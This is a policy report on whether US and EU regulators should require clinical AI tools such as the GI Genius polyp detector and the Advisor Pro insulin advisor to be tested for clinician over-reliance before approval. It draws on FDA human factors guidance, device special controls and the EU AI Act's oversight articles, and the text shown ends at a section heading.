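# Should regulators test clinical AI tools for over-reliance before approving them?

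## How clinical AI is approved, and what over-reliance means

A clinical decision-support tool is software that informs a clinician's decision about a patient but does not make it. It might mark a suspicious area on a scan or recommend a drug or dose. Many of these tools now use artificial intelligence (AI), which in this setting usually means a model trained on large collections of past cases. A faulty tool can injure patients, so US and European law treats much of this software as a medical device, and a company must satisfy a regulator or a certifying body before selling it.

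Regulators judge a clinical AI tool largely on its standalone accuracy, which is how often it is right when tested without a user. But patients are affected by what the clinician does with the output. A clinician who trusts a good tool will catch disease that would otherwise have been missed. The same clinician may also over-rely on the tool, which means following it when it is wrong despite contrary evidence on the screen or in the patient's record. The policy question is whether developers should have to assess and limit over-reliance before approval.

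The number of AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States is growing quickly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, keeps a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the list held about 1,450 devices in June 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total above 1,600 by September, with radiology well ahead of other specialties.

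### Two tools and what they leave to the clinician

GI Genius, from the Dublin company Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, assists with colonoscopy. An endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. GI Genius sits between the camera's video processor and the monitor. When the software detects a likely lesion, it draws a green square over it on the live picture and plays a short sound.

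The FDA (2026) clearance file for the current version reports that the tool detects about 88% of lesions, so by that measure it misses roughly one in eight. On average, the software marks a polyp in only about 60% of the frames that show it, and it draws a false square in just under 2% of the frames that show none. The file also reports about ten false alarms per patient that last longer than half a second, and nearly a hundred shorter ones. The endoscopist therefore has to dismiss squares that mark nothing and keep searching where no square appears. Continuing to search is probably harder, because the screen looks the same when the software misses a polyp as when the bowel is healthy.

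Advisor Pro, software from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, uses a patient's glucose readings, insulin doses and meals to recommend changes to background insulin and to the ratios that determine mealtime doses, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the 2021 version. A physician can approve, reject or change the recommendation before it reaches the patient.

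The software uses limited information about the patient and assumes that everything else affecting glucose is stable. If the patient has recently changed the dose of another glucose-lowering drug, the recommendation may be wrong, and the FDA summary includes a warning of possible harm in that case. The physician may well know about the other drug, and the purpose of the physician's review here is to supply facts that the software lacks.

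Both products are what an FDA glossary calls assistive AI, which only provides suggestions or information to a human decision-maker. Autonomous AI is at the other end of the spectrum; an example is a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. Over-reliance is a problem with assistive AI because it requires a person who could have decided otherwise. But a physician who approves every insulin recommendation without reading it is using Advisor Pro almost as autonomous AI.

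Most authorised devices analyse images or physiological signals, but regulators have begun to authorise devices that use language models. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company describes as the first device software to use patient-facing large language models.

### The routes to market

US law sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most AI devices have been placed in class II. Devices can reach the market by three routes, in which the FDA "clears" a device through the 510(k) route, "grants" a De Novo request or "approves" a premarket approval application, though people commonly call all three approval.

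Most AI devices take the **510(k)** route, named after a section of the device statute. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. Reviewers compare intended use, technology and performance. The company does not have to produce independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, as TechTarget reports in *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The predicate can be an earlier version of the same device. For its May 2026 clearance, GI Genius relied on the version the FDA cleared in 2024 and on clinical validation from the original application. When DreaMed extended Advisor Pro from insulin pumps to injections, its evidence was an assessment of the design changes and a survey of experts that did not affect any patient's care.

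A novel device has no predicate, so by default the law places it in class III, however modest its risk. The company can file a **De Novo** request asking the FDA to move it to class I or II. For a class II device, the FDA sets "special controls", conditions that every later device of the same type must also meet. Competitors may then use the device as a predicate and take the less burdensome 510(k) route. Both example tools took the De Novo route. The FDA (2018) granted Advisor Pro's request in June of that year, and it classified GI Genius in April 2021 in an order that the Federal Register (2023) later published. In that order, the FDA named false results from "user overreliance on the device" among the risks.

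Class III devices need **premarket approval**, the most demanding form of review. The company must develop clinical evidence to support its own product. Few AI tools have gone through this process.

The European Union has no central agency that approves medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class generally engages a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to certify devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file, including the clinical evaluation. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then affix the CE mark and sell the device throughout the Union. A product can reach the EU and US markets at different times. Newmarker (2018) reports in *DreaMed Diabetes wins FDA authorization to market insulin therapy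 management platform* that Advisor Pro obtained its CE mark, under the earlier EU rules, about four months before the FDA's decision.

Some decision-support software needs no approval because Congress has excluded it from the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or continuous glucose readings, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), so GI Genius and Advisor Pro are still devices.

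Judging by the public record, these routes reveal fairly little about a tool in clinical use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published papers for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. TechTarget notes that companies led 32 of the 34 trials and that the designs concentrated on accuracy. The search would miss studies that a company showed only to the FDA, so the count understates the testing that reviewers have seen, but it is a fair measure of what a hospital can look up before buying.

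### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI tool's wrong output, or failing to act because the tool wrongly flagged nothing, when the user could have known better. For example, Advisor Pro might recommend more insulin for a patient who has just increased another glucose-lowering drug. If the patient mentioned the change and the physician approves the recommendation anyway, the physician has over-relied. If the patient told nobody and nothing in the record hinted at the change, the physician made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because trust in a well-tested tool can be justified even when the tool is wrong. If such cases counted as over-reliance, so would every tool error that a clinician accepted, and the concept would add nothing to the tool's error rate.

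Whether a clinician "could have known better" is a judgement, so researchers need an observable substitute. They usually use what the same clinician, or a comparable one, decides about the same case without the tool. This measure is imperfect because an unaided clinician is sometimes right by luck, but it lets researchers quantify the idea.

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which clinicians reject or ignore a tool's output when it is right. Human factors researchers have long called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". A warning that makes clinicians suspicious of everything a tool produces may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) argue for "calibrated reliance", in which surgeons know when a system is likely to be reliable and when their own judgement should prevail.

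Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, is narrower than over-reliance, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, uses an older definition from aviation and automation research, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, since revised, described the bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*). The agency added that the bias may be stronger when software offers one specific answer instead of a list of options. Vaishya and Vaish suspect that fluent prose from a language model has a similar effect, because it makes agreeing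 easier and can hide uncertainty.

Distinguishing the tendency from the behaviour is useful because over-reliance has other causes too. A radiologist with forty scans left to read may accept a marker without checking it to save time. A junior doctor may fear blame for overriding the computer, or may have heard an inflated figure for its accuracy. A test that records only what clinicians do will detect over-reliance from any of these causes, but it won't identify the cause, which must be known to choose a remedy.

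Wrong outputs lead clinicians to make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an endoscopist removes harmless tissue because GI Genius placed a green square over it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the endoscopist overlooks a polyp that GI Genius left unmarked. Advisor Pro mainly leads to commission errors, since its output is usually a proposed action. A detection tool can lead to both, and its omission errors are harder for anyone present to notice.

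Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after long use of a tool. It develops more slowly than over-reliance and appears when clinicians work without the tool, rather than when they use it and it is wrong. Vaishya and Vaish cite endoscopists who found fewer adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancerous, when they returned to unaided colonoscopy after a period with AI. They consider this pattern consistent with fading skill, but it does not prove that skill faded.

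Loss of skill can hide over-reliance. If over-reliance means missing what one could have found alone, a clinician who has lost the ability to find it no longer counts as over-relying, even though the patient is no better off. Any measurement therefore depends on whose unaided performance is the baseline and when it was recorded.

### One habit of trust in two hospitals

In an invented example, 100 patients all have the same disease. A clinician working alone finds 80 of them. At Hospital A, an AI tool finds 90, and the clinician alone would have found 6 of the 10 it misses.

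When working with the tool, the clinician accepts 88 of its 90 correct finds. Of the 6 patients the tool missed but the clinician would have found alone, the clinician now finds only 1, because they stop searching early when the tool flags nothing. The team therefore finds 88 plus 1, or 89 patients. If the clinician had examined every case as carefully as before and then consulted the tool, the team would have found 88 plus 6, or 94.

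Hospital B buys the same tool, but there it finds only 60 of 100 patients. A tool's performance can drop like this when a hospital's patients or data collection methods differ from those used to train it, which is one form of what the FDA glossary calls data drift. Of the 40 patients the tool misses, the clinician working alone would have found 24 but now finds only 4. The clinician also accepts 58 of the tool's 60 correct finds, so together they find 62 patients, compared with the 80 the clinician would have found without the tool.

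| Out of 100 patients with the disease | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone finds | 80 | 80 |
| Tool alone finds | 90 | 60 |
| Tool's finds that the clinician accepts | 88 | 58 |
| Tool's misses that the clinician alone would have found | 6 | 24 |
| Of these, still found when using the tool | 1 | 4 |
| **Clinician and tool together find** | **89** | **62** |
| Together, with fully independent review | 94 | 82 |

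At Hospital A, the team misses 11 patients. Two are cases of under-reliance, where the clinician rejected a correct finding from the tool. Five are omission errors caused by over-reliance. The other four had a disease that neither the tool nor the unaided clinician would have caught, so the clinician's trust in the tool was not to blame. At Hospital B, the team misses 38 patients: 2 through under-reliance, 20 through over-reliance, and 16 because neither the tool nor the unaided clinician would have caught the disease.

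The clinician behaves almost the same way at both hospitals, accepting nearly all of the tool's finds and still catching one in six of the patients whom only a human would have caught. Yet with the tool, the clinician catches 9 more patients than when working unaided at Hospital A, and 18 fewer at Hospital B.

In this example, the clinician's habit of trusting the tool raises the sensitivity it needs to do no harm from roughly 54% to roughly 80%. Let *s* be the number of patients out of 100 that the tool finds, and suppose the clinician accepts 97% of those finds. Suppose also that the clinician alone would have caught 60% of the patients the tool misses (the proportion at both hospitals), but when using the tool catches only one-sixth of those, or 10% of the misses. The team then finds about 0.97*s* + 0.10(100 − *s*) patients, which equals the 80 that the clinician finds unaided when *s*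 is about 80. With fully independent review, the second term becomes 0.60(100 − *s*) and the break-even point falls to about 54.

The example leaves out healthy patients, among whom false alarms would produce commission errors. It also assumes that clinicians at Hospital B go on trusting a tool that has become much worse. Some would not. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite earlier work in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err. But people have to see the error first, and a tumour the tool fails to flag may not be found for months or years.

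A tool's standalone accuracy doesn't show how well a team will perform with it. If the tool finds 90 of 100 patients, the team might find 88, 89 or 94. Comparing the team's performance with unaided performance is more informative, but at Hospital A it would show a rise from 80 to 89 and look like a success. To identify the five lost patients, an investigator has to examine separately the cases that the tool got wrong but the clinician alone would have got right. Hospital A has six such cases in every hundred patients with the disease.

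## What US reviewers ask about how clinicians use an AI tool

The FDA examines how clinicians use a device mainly through human factors assessment, which studies the mistakes people make when using it. The agency's examples include infusion pumps and blood lancets, where the obvious mistakes are entering a wrong setting or mishandling a blade. Over-reliance fits this approach less neatly, because an endoscopist can operate GI Genius perfectly and still miss a polyp by trusting the tool when it flags nothing.

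The FDA's guidance document *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to reduce use errors through design. A second FDA guidance document, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), covers how much of that work a company should submit when it applies to sell a device.

The FDA issued a draft of the content guidance under a different title in 2016, replaced that draft in December 2022, published the final version on 29 May 2026 and began applying it on 1 August. Lenz (2026) writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the FDA had requested human factors information for years, but companies could not always tell which devices needed testing, especially on the 510(k) route. In July 2026 the agency said it planned minor changes to keep the older guidance consistent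 with the new one, and it reissued the older guidance in August.

Neither document is binding. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations, including the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation. That regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to include usability in their design requirements and to validate the design. Manufacturers decide, under their own procedures, when meeting these requirements calls for a test with users.

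### The table of tasks and errors

The starting point is a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists each task the user performs, how the user might get it wrong, what harm could follow and how the company controls the risk. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm.

The headings below come from a template that Fiala and Maiorana (2026), of the FDA's human factors team, presented in slides on the content guidance. The entries are invented and show how a company might record over-reliance on each of the two example tools.

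| Heading | GI Genius | Advisor Pro |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Inspect the bowel wall when no square is showing | Review a proposed insulin dose before approving it |
| Possible use error | Endoscopist searches less carefully because the software has flagged nothing | Physician approves the dose without considering a recent change to another drug |
| Hazardous situation | A polyp stays in the bowel | The patient takes too much insulin |
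| Potential harm | Late diagnosis of cancer | Severe low blood sugar |
| Severity | Serious | Serious |
| Critical task | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control | Warning in the instructions | On-screen question about other drugs |
| Method of checking the control | Simulated procedure with polyps that the software misses | Simulated consultation with a wrong recommendation |

A company could complete its table without rows like these. A missed polyp is also an algorithm failure, so the company might cover it under software testing and list only tasks such as connecting the unit to the video processor. The human factors validation test, in which representative users try out the final design, is supposed to trace back to the table. So if the table does not list accepting a wrong output as a possible use error, the company has little reason to show test users a wrong output.

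According to the transcript of an FDA session on the guidance in July 2026, Maiorana said that the analysis should assess all user tasks, critical or not. Deciding whether to trust the output is most of what the user of a decision-support tool does, so a complete analysis ought to include it. But the template has no heading for this decision, so whether the analysis covers it depends largely on whether the company's engineers or the FDA reviewer think to ask about it.

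### Four decisions and three categories

The company then works through a flowchart with four decision points, which leads to one of three submission categories.

- **Decision Point A:** Is the company modifying a device that the FDA has already authorised, or reusing the interface and human factors evidence of another device it sells? If so, it goes to B. Otherwise it goes to C.
- **Decision Point B:** Does anything change in the user interface, the intended users, the intended uses, the places of use, the training or the labelling? If nothing does, the submission falls in Category 1. Otherwise the company goes to C.
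- **Decision Point C:** Does a new device involve any critical tasks, or does a modification add critical tasks or affect existing ones? If not, the submission falls in Category 2. If so, the company goes to D.
- **Decision Point D:** Should the company submit new validation test data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls? If not, the submission falls in Category 2. If so, it falls in Category 3.

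For Category 1, the company submits a conclusion and a short summary. For Category 2, it also describes the users, uses, settings, training and interface, summarises known use problems, and explains why it is not submitting a validation test. For Category 3, it submits a full human factors report with the same descriptions and summary of known problems, plus its early evaluations, the use-related risk analysis and the details of a validation test on the final design.

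In the FDA's examples, enlarging an implanted infusion pump's drug reservoir changes the labelling but affects no critical task, so the submission falls in Category 2. Replacing the physician's monochrome programmer with a colour touchscreen affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors, so the company submits a Category 3 report. A new blood lancet involves critical tasks but falls in Category 2 because its simple design resembles lancets sold for many years.

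Decision Point D leaves companies the most discretion, as Fiala acknowledged at the July session. The factors have no fixed order of importance, and Maiorana declined to define a complex interface, partly because AI and other new features keep changing what counts as complex. But according to Fiala and Maiorana's slides, companies will probably need to submit validation data for interfaces used for programming, monitoring or changing settings.

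Two of the factors may be poor guides to over-reliance. A physician can approve an insulin dose without thinking when a screen shows one dose and an "approve" button, and a more demanding interface might slow them down. Yet that screen is simple by most measures, which counts against the need for a test. The history of use can also mislead. People notice and report a wrongly programmed pump, but an endoscopist who misses a polyp the tool didn't mark usually has nothing to report, so a detection tool could cause many omission errors and still have a clean record.

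The category determines what the company submits but not the standard of testing. In response to a question asked before the July session, Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep their human factors records even when they do not submit them. A Category 1 or 2 submission therefore might not show whether the company studied over-reliance thoroughly or not at all.

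### A better algorithm behind the same green square

One example in the guidance closely resembles GI Genius. A company that sells an FDA-cleared polyp detector improves the algorithm's ability to detect lesions. The company answers yes at Decision Point A because it is modifying an authorised device. It answers no at Decision Point B because the interface, users, uses, settings, training and labelling all stay the same. The submission therefore falls in Category 1.

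In the FDA's two-paragraph sample wording for this case, the company declares that the intended users can operate the device without serious use errors and that the algorithm change does not affect the interface, labelling or training. The company says it is therefore submitting no new human factors test data.

This makes sense for the mistakes that human factors engineers usually look for. An endoscopist who understood the green square before the update will understand it afterwards. But reliance also depends on how often the tool is right, and the update changes that. If people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, as earlier research suggests, they may rely more on one that errs less often. Fewer false alarms could also make endoscopists more likely to trust each remaining square. And the new algorithm may miss different kinds of polyps, so an endoscopist who had learned which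 kinds the old one missed would now be watching for the wrong ones.

An update that helps the software find more polyps could still lower the total found if the endoscopist searches less carefully. Suppose the software finds 88 of every 100 polyps, roughly the figure in the GI Genius clearance file, and the endoscopist accepts 97% of those finds and catches half of the polyps the software misses. Together they find about 91. If an update raises the software's figure to 92 and the endoscopist still catches half of its misses, they find about 93. If the endoscopist relaxes and catches only a tenth of the misses, they find about 90, fewer than before the update. The update raises the total only if the endoscopist catches more than about 27% of the misses.

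Apart from the 88%, these figures are invented, and a drop in vigilance that large may be unusual. Many updates will be too small for anyone to notice in daily work. But whether or not vigilance dropped, standalone testing would show the updated tool finding four more polyps in every hundred, and the Category 1 statement would be the same.

### Device rules that name over-reliance

The FDA has gone further than guidance for some types of device, because its special controls for class II devices are legally binding. When it classified GI Genius in 2021, it set special controls for all polyp detectors.

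The order in the Federal Register lists three ways a polyp detector can lead to a wrong result. One is algorithm failure, for which the FDA relies on clinical testing, non-clinical testing, software checks and labelling. Another is a software or hardware failure, such as incompatibility with other equipment, which can make the detector miss lesions. The order treats user over-reliance as a separate hazard, but the controls it lists for this are only labelling and a usability assessment, not clinical testing.

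The labelling must warn against over-reliance and state that the device does not replace clinical decision-making. The usability assessment must show that the intended users "can safely and correctly use the device". The regulation does not define correct use. A manufacturer could plausibly meet the requirement with a demanding assessment that includes polyps the software misses and counts how many the endoscopists still find, or with a much easier one that checks whether they can connect the unit, recognise the square and understand the warning.

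Companies do carry out such assessments. The 510(k) summary for SKOUT, another polyp detector, reports a human factors validation that followed FDA guidance, according to a database run by the consultancy Innolitics. A hospital cannot tell from such a statement whether the test included any wrong outputs from the tool.

Clinical testing of a polyp detector must also reflect the expected conditions of use. If a company compares colonoscopies with and without the software, the result will include any harm from over-reliance, since the endoscopists in the trial can over-rely too. That harm would be hard to see because the result combines the polyps missed through over-reliance with the extra ones found using the software into a single net gain, as it did at Hospital A.

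The regulation also complicates the FDA's Category 1 example. The labelling of a polyp detector must include a summary of its standalone performance testing. A company that improves its algorithm will presumably want to publish the better figures, which would change the labelling. On a strict reading, the company would then answer yes at Decision Point B and go on to Decision Point C. If it concluded that the update affects no critical task, it would end up in Category 2, where it would have to describe more but still wouldn't have to submit a validation test.

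The FDA's *Sepsis ImmunoScore* decision created a class II device type for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA defined the type as an adjunct that is not intended to be the "sole determining factor" in assessing a patient. A clinician who treats the score as decisive is using the device in a way its maker did not intend. That may matter if a court has to assign blame, but the definition does not show how often clinicians do this.

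A March 2026 order in the Federal Register moved optical devices for detecting melanoma and devices that measure the skin's electrical impedance from class III to class II. Companies can now market similar products through the 510(k) route, and any binding requirement about how clinicians use them would most naturally go in the special controls.

Special controls are most useful when a reviewer checks compliance before sale. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) responds to a petition to exempt certain radiology software, including triage tools that notify clinicians of urgent cases, from 510(k) review. Under an exemption, companies would no longer have to send the FDA a usability assessment before selling these products.

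The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a general document on AI devices issued in January 2025, could fill some of the gaps between these rules. It includes an appendix on usability evaluation and a sample model card, a short standard summary of an AI model for its users. But it was issued as a draft marked "Not for Implementation" and will represent the agency's thinking only when it is final. Even then, its recommendations would not bind companies as the polyp rule does.

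### The grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models that answer questions in free text. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

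The paper proposes to judge risk on a grid with two axes. The activity axis describes how independently the software acts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct action, such as a score for future heart disease
- information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
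- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The consequences axis is how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts equally independently in both cases. Advice on adjusting background insulin, which is close to what Advisor Pro provides, ranks high although it is only information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

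The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a recommendation may direct action even if it avoids the word "recommend" or ends by telling the patient to talk to a doctor. A conversation can also start with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations.

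The FDA is considering whether to rank some tools as higher risk because their users are less able to spot an error. These include tools that patients use themselves and tools that produce measurements users cannot check independently. The FDA has also asked about tools used by generalists in place of specialists, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Strictly speaking, users cannot over-rely on an output they have no way to check, but the tool's errors then reach the patient uncaught, which is a good reason to demand higher standalone accuracy.

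The grid has a weakness in dealing with over-reliance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares it to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks that combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, more autonomy makes harm more likely because people oversee the software less. This assumes that clinicians actually supervise the less autonomous tools, but a physician who approves every proposed action without reading it is not supervising. A developer can state in its application that a clinician will supervise the tool, but only a study of clinicians at work can show how much they do so.

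Covington also notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to classes I, II and III.

### Which of the proposed tests would observe reliance

The FDA is considering a two-stage evaluation before approval, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The company would first benchmark the finished product with large numbers of standard tests outside patient care, then confirm the results under clinical or realistic conditions. It would choose benchmark elements to suit the product's use and risk. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers of such products, lists ten elements.

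| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Escalating too late, too little or too much |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
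| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Dose calculations and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs and rewording |
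| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect and literacy level |
| Agentic conduct | Multi-step tasks | Recognising tool errors and pausing for a human before irreversible steps |

Automation bias is listed under communication and comprehension, which is reasonable if the concern is how the software expresses itself. Graders can mark down an answer that sounds certain without good reason or pressures the reader to agree. The calibration tests are also relevant, because an answer that expresses doubt where it is warranted gives the user a cue to check. But automation bias is a tendency in people, so a benchmark that scores only the software's answers can at most measure features likely to encourage it. Similarly, testers can confirm that an agent pauses for human approval before an irreversible step, but the pause helps only if someone reads what they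 are approving.

Lenz says that non-clinical benchmarks may miss problems with user interaction and workflow, which is why the FDA is also considering clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five forms of this confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. They differ widely in what they could reveal about clinicians' reliance on a tool.

**Retrospective evaluation** means running the software on real inputs from past patients. No one uses the output to treat patients, so the evaluation measures only the software.

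**Shadow deployment** runs the software during live care but hides its output from clinicians. It cannot measure reliance either, because clinicians never see the advice. But if investigators record the clinicians' unaided decisions and the software's hidden advice, and later establish the right answer, they can still count the cases in which the software was wrong and the clinician was right. At Hospital A, there were six such cases per hundred patients with the disease. This count shows how many patients over-reliance could harm, but not how many it would actually harm.

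**Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors as patients. If the actor only talks to a patient-facing chatbot, no clinician takes part. If a clinician uses the software while seeing the actor, the session could test reliance directly, and investigators could have the software give wrong advice without endangering anyone. Advisor Pro would suit such a test. The actor would mention a new drug that the software doesn't account for, and investigators would see whether the physician changes the dose.

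In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge the software's output on real cases. They would catch errors, but they know that finding errors is their job, while a physician with a full waiting room has other work to attend to. Adjudication is therefore likely to make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

**A prospective study** follows new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial. When clinicians use the software's output to make decisions, they can over-rely on it, and a trial that compares them with unaided colleagues will capture the overall effect. Measuring over-reliance separately would still depend on the cases the software got wrong, which may be few if it is accurate.

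The proposed standard of comparison also favours standalone accuracy. For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. This shows whether the software matches a clinician, but not whether a clinician does better with the software than without it.

The FDA suggests that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, and it asks separately whether closer monitoring after approval could justify accepting more uncertainty before it. Under the paper's approach, a developer might therefore complete benchmarking and a retrospective evaluation before any clinician had used the tool to make a decision. The human factors guidance would still apply, but a test of reliance would again depend largely on whether the company had listed trusting a wrong answer as a possible use error.

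## What European, British and international rules ask

The FDA's binding rules mention over-reliance for individual types of device, such as polyp detectors. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers most sectors, mentions automation bias for every AI system it classes as high-risk. Its duties for high-risk systems will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to reduce use error but does not mention AI.

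An AI device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6) lists devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, and most class I devices as not. EU device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, so GI Genius and Advisor Pro would both be high-risk. A tool that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption would not be, although clinicians can over-rely on it just as easily.

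### What the AI Act asks of developers and hospitals

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. This oversight should limit risks both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a company that instructs endoscopists to search the whole bowel can still foresee that some will search less carefully when the system marks nothing.

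The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the developer must enable overseers to do. They should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They should also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the system, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision-support tools do.

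The wording on automation bias requires the developer only to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias. A physician who is aware of it can still approve a wrong insulin dose. All the listed duties also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

A developer can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For example, DreaMed might add a question about other drugs to Advisor Pro's approval screen, or tell clinics to have a nurse update the drug list before the physician opens the recommendation. Either way, the developer has to identify the measure before selling the product.

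Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the developer and the authorities.

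The article does not mention automation bias, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources when they carry out the developer's measures. A hospital could give a well-trained radiologist more scans than anyone can check properly and claim to have complied. A regulator might answer that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text is unclear on this.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties fits the psychology of automation bias badly. Developers control the screen and the instructions, but hospitals control workload, training and whether anyone holds clinicians accountable for their decisions, and all of these affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 can plausibly be read together to require hospitals to help staff stay aware of the bias too, though a court might disagree. Because hospitals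 control workload, a developer can simulate a heavy workload in a test before approval but cannot promise that its customers will avoid one.

### Could a notified body fail a product?

In principle, a notified body could refuse to certify a product for not meeting Article 14. It would check compliance during the ordinary assessment under device law, not in a separate AI procedure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows which of the Act's own inspection powers carry over to that assessment.

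The developer's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. It must also include the test procedures, signed test reports, and the metrics used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements. If the file is insufficient, the notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the notified body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". The AI Act's paragraph on refusing certificates does not apply to devices, so a notified body would refuse under device law, which does not let it certify a product that fails the requirements.

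A notified body could most easily defend refusing a file that contains no assessment of human oversight. Refusal would be harder to defend if the file reported a simulation in which physicians approved most of the wrong insulin doses despite a prominent warning. The notified body could reasonably conclude that people cannot oversee the product effectively. But the company could reply that the physicians knew about automation bias, which is all the Act's wording on automation bias requires, and that the Act sets no acceptable rate of wrong approvals. The notified body would then have to defend its own threshold.

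A notified body might also never open the relevant file. For many class IIa and IIb devices, it examines the technical files of only a representative sample. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that these sampling rules still apply to high-risk AI devices. If a company has a dozen similar imaging tools, the notified body might therefore examine the evidence on oversight for only one or two of them.

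Under the AI Act, an update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". An unplanned change counts as one if it alters the tool's intended purpose or affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14 on human oversight. If an improved polyp detector like the one in the FDA's example led endoscopists to search less carefully, one could argue that the update had affected oversight even though the green square looked the same. But somebody would first have to examine how the update changed endoscopists' behaviour. A developer can also avoid a new assessment by describing the change in advance and having the original assessment cover it.

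Notified bodies that already certify medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the duties begin.

### The older duty to reduce use error

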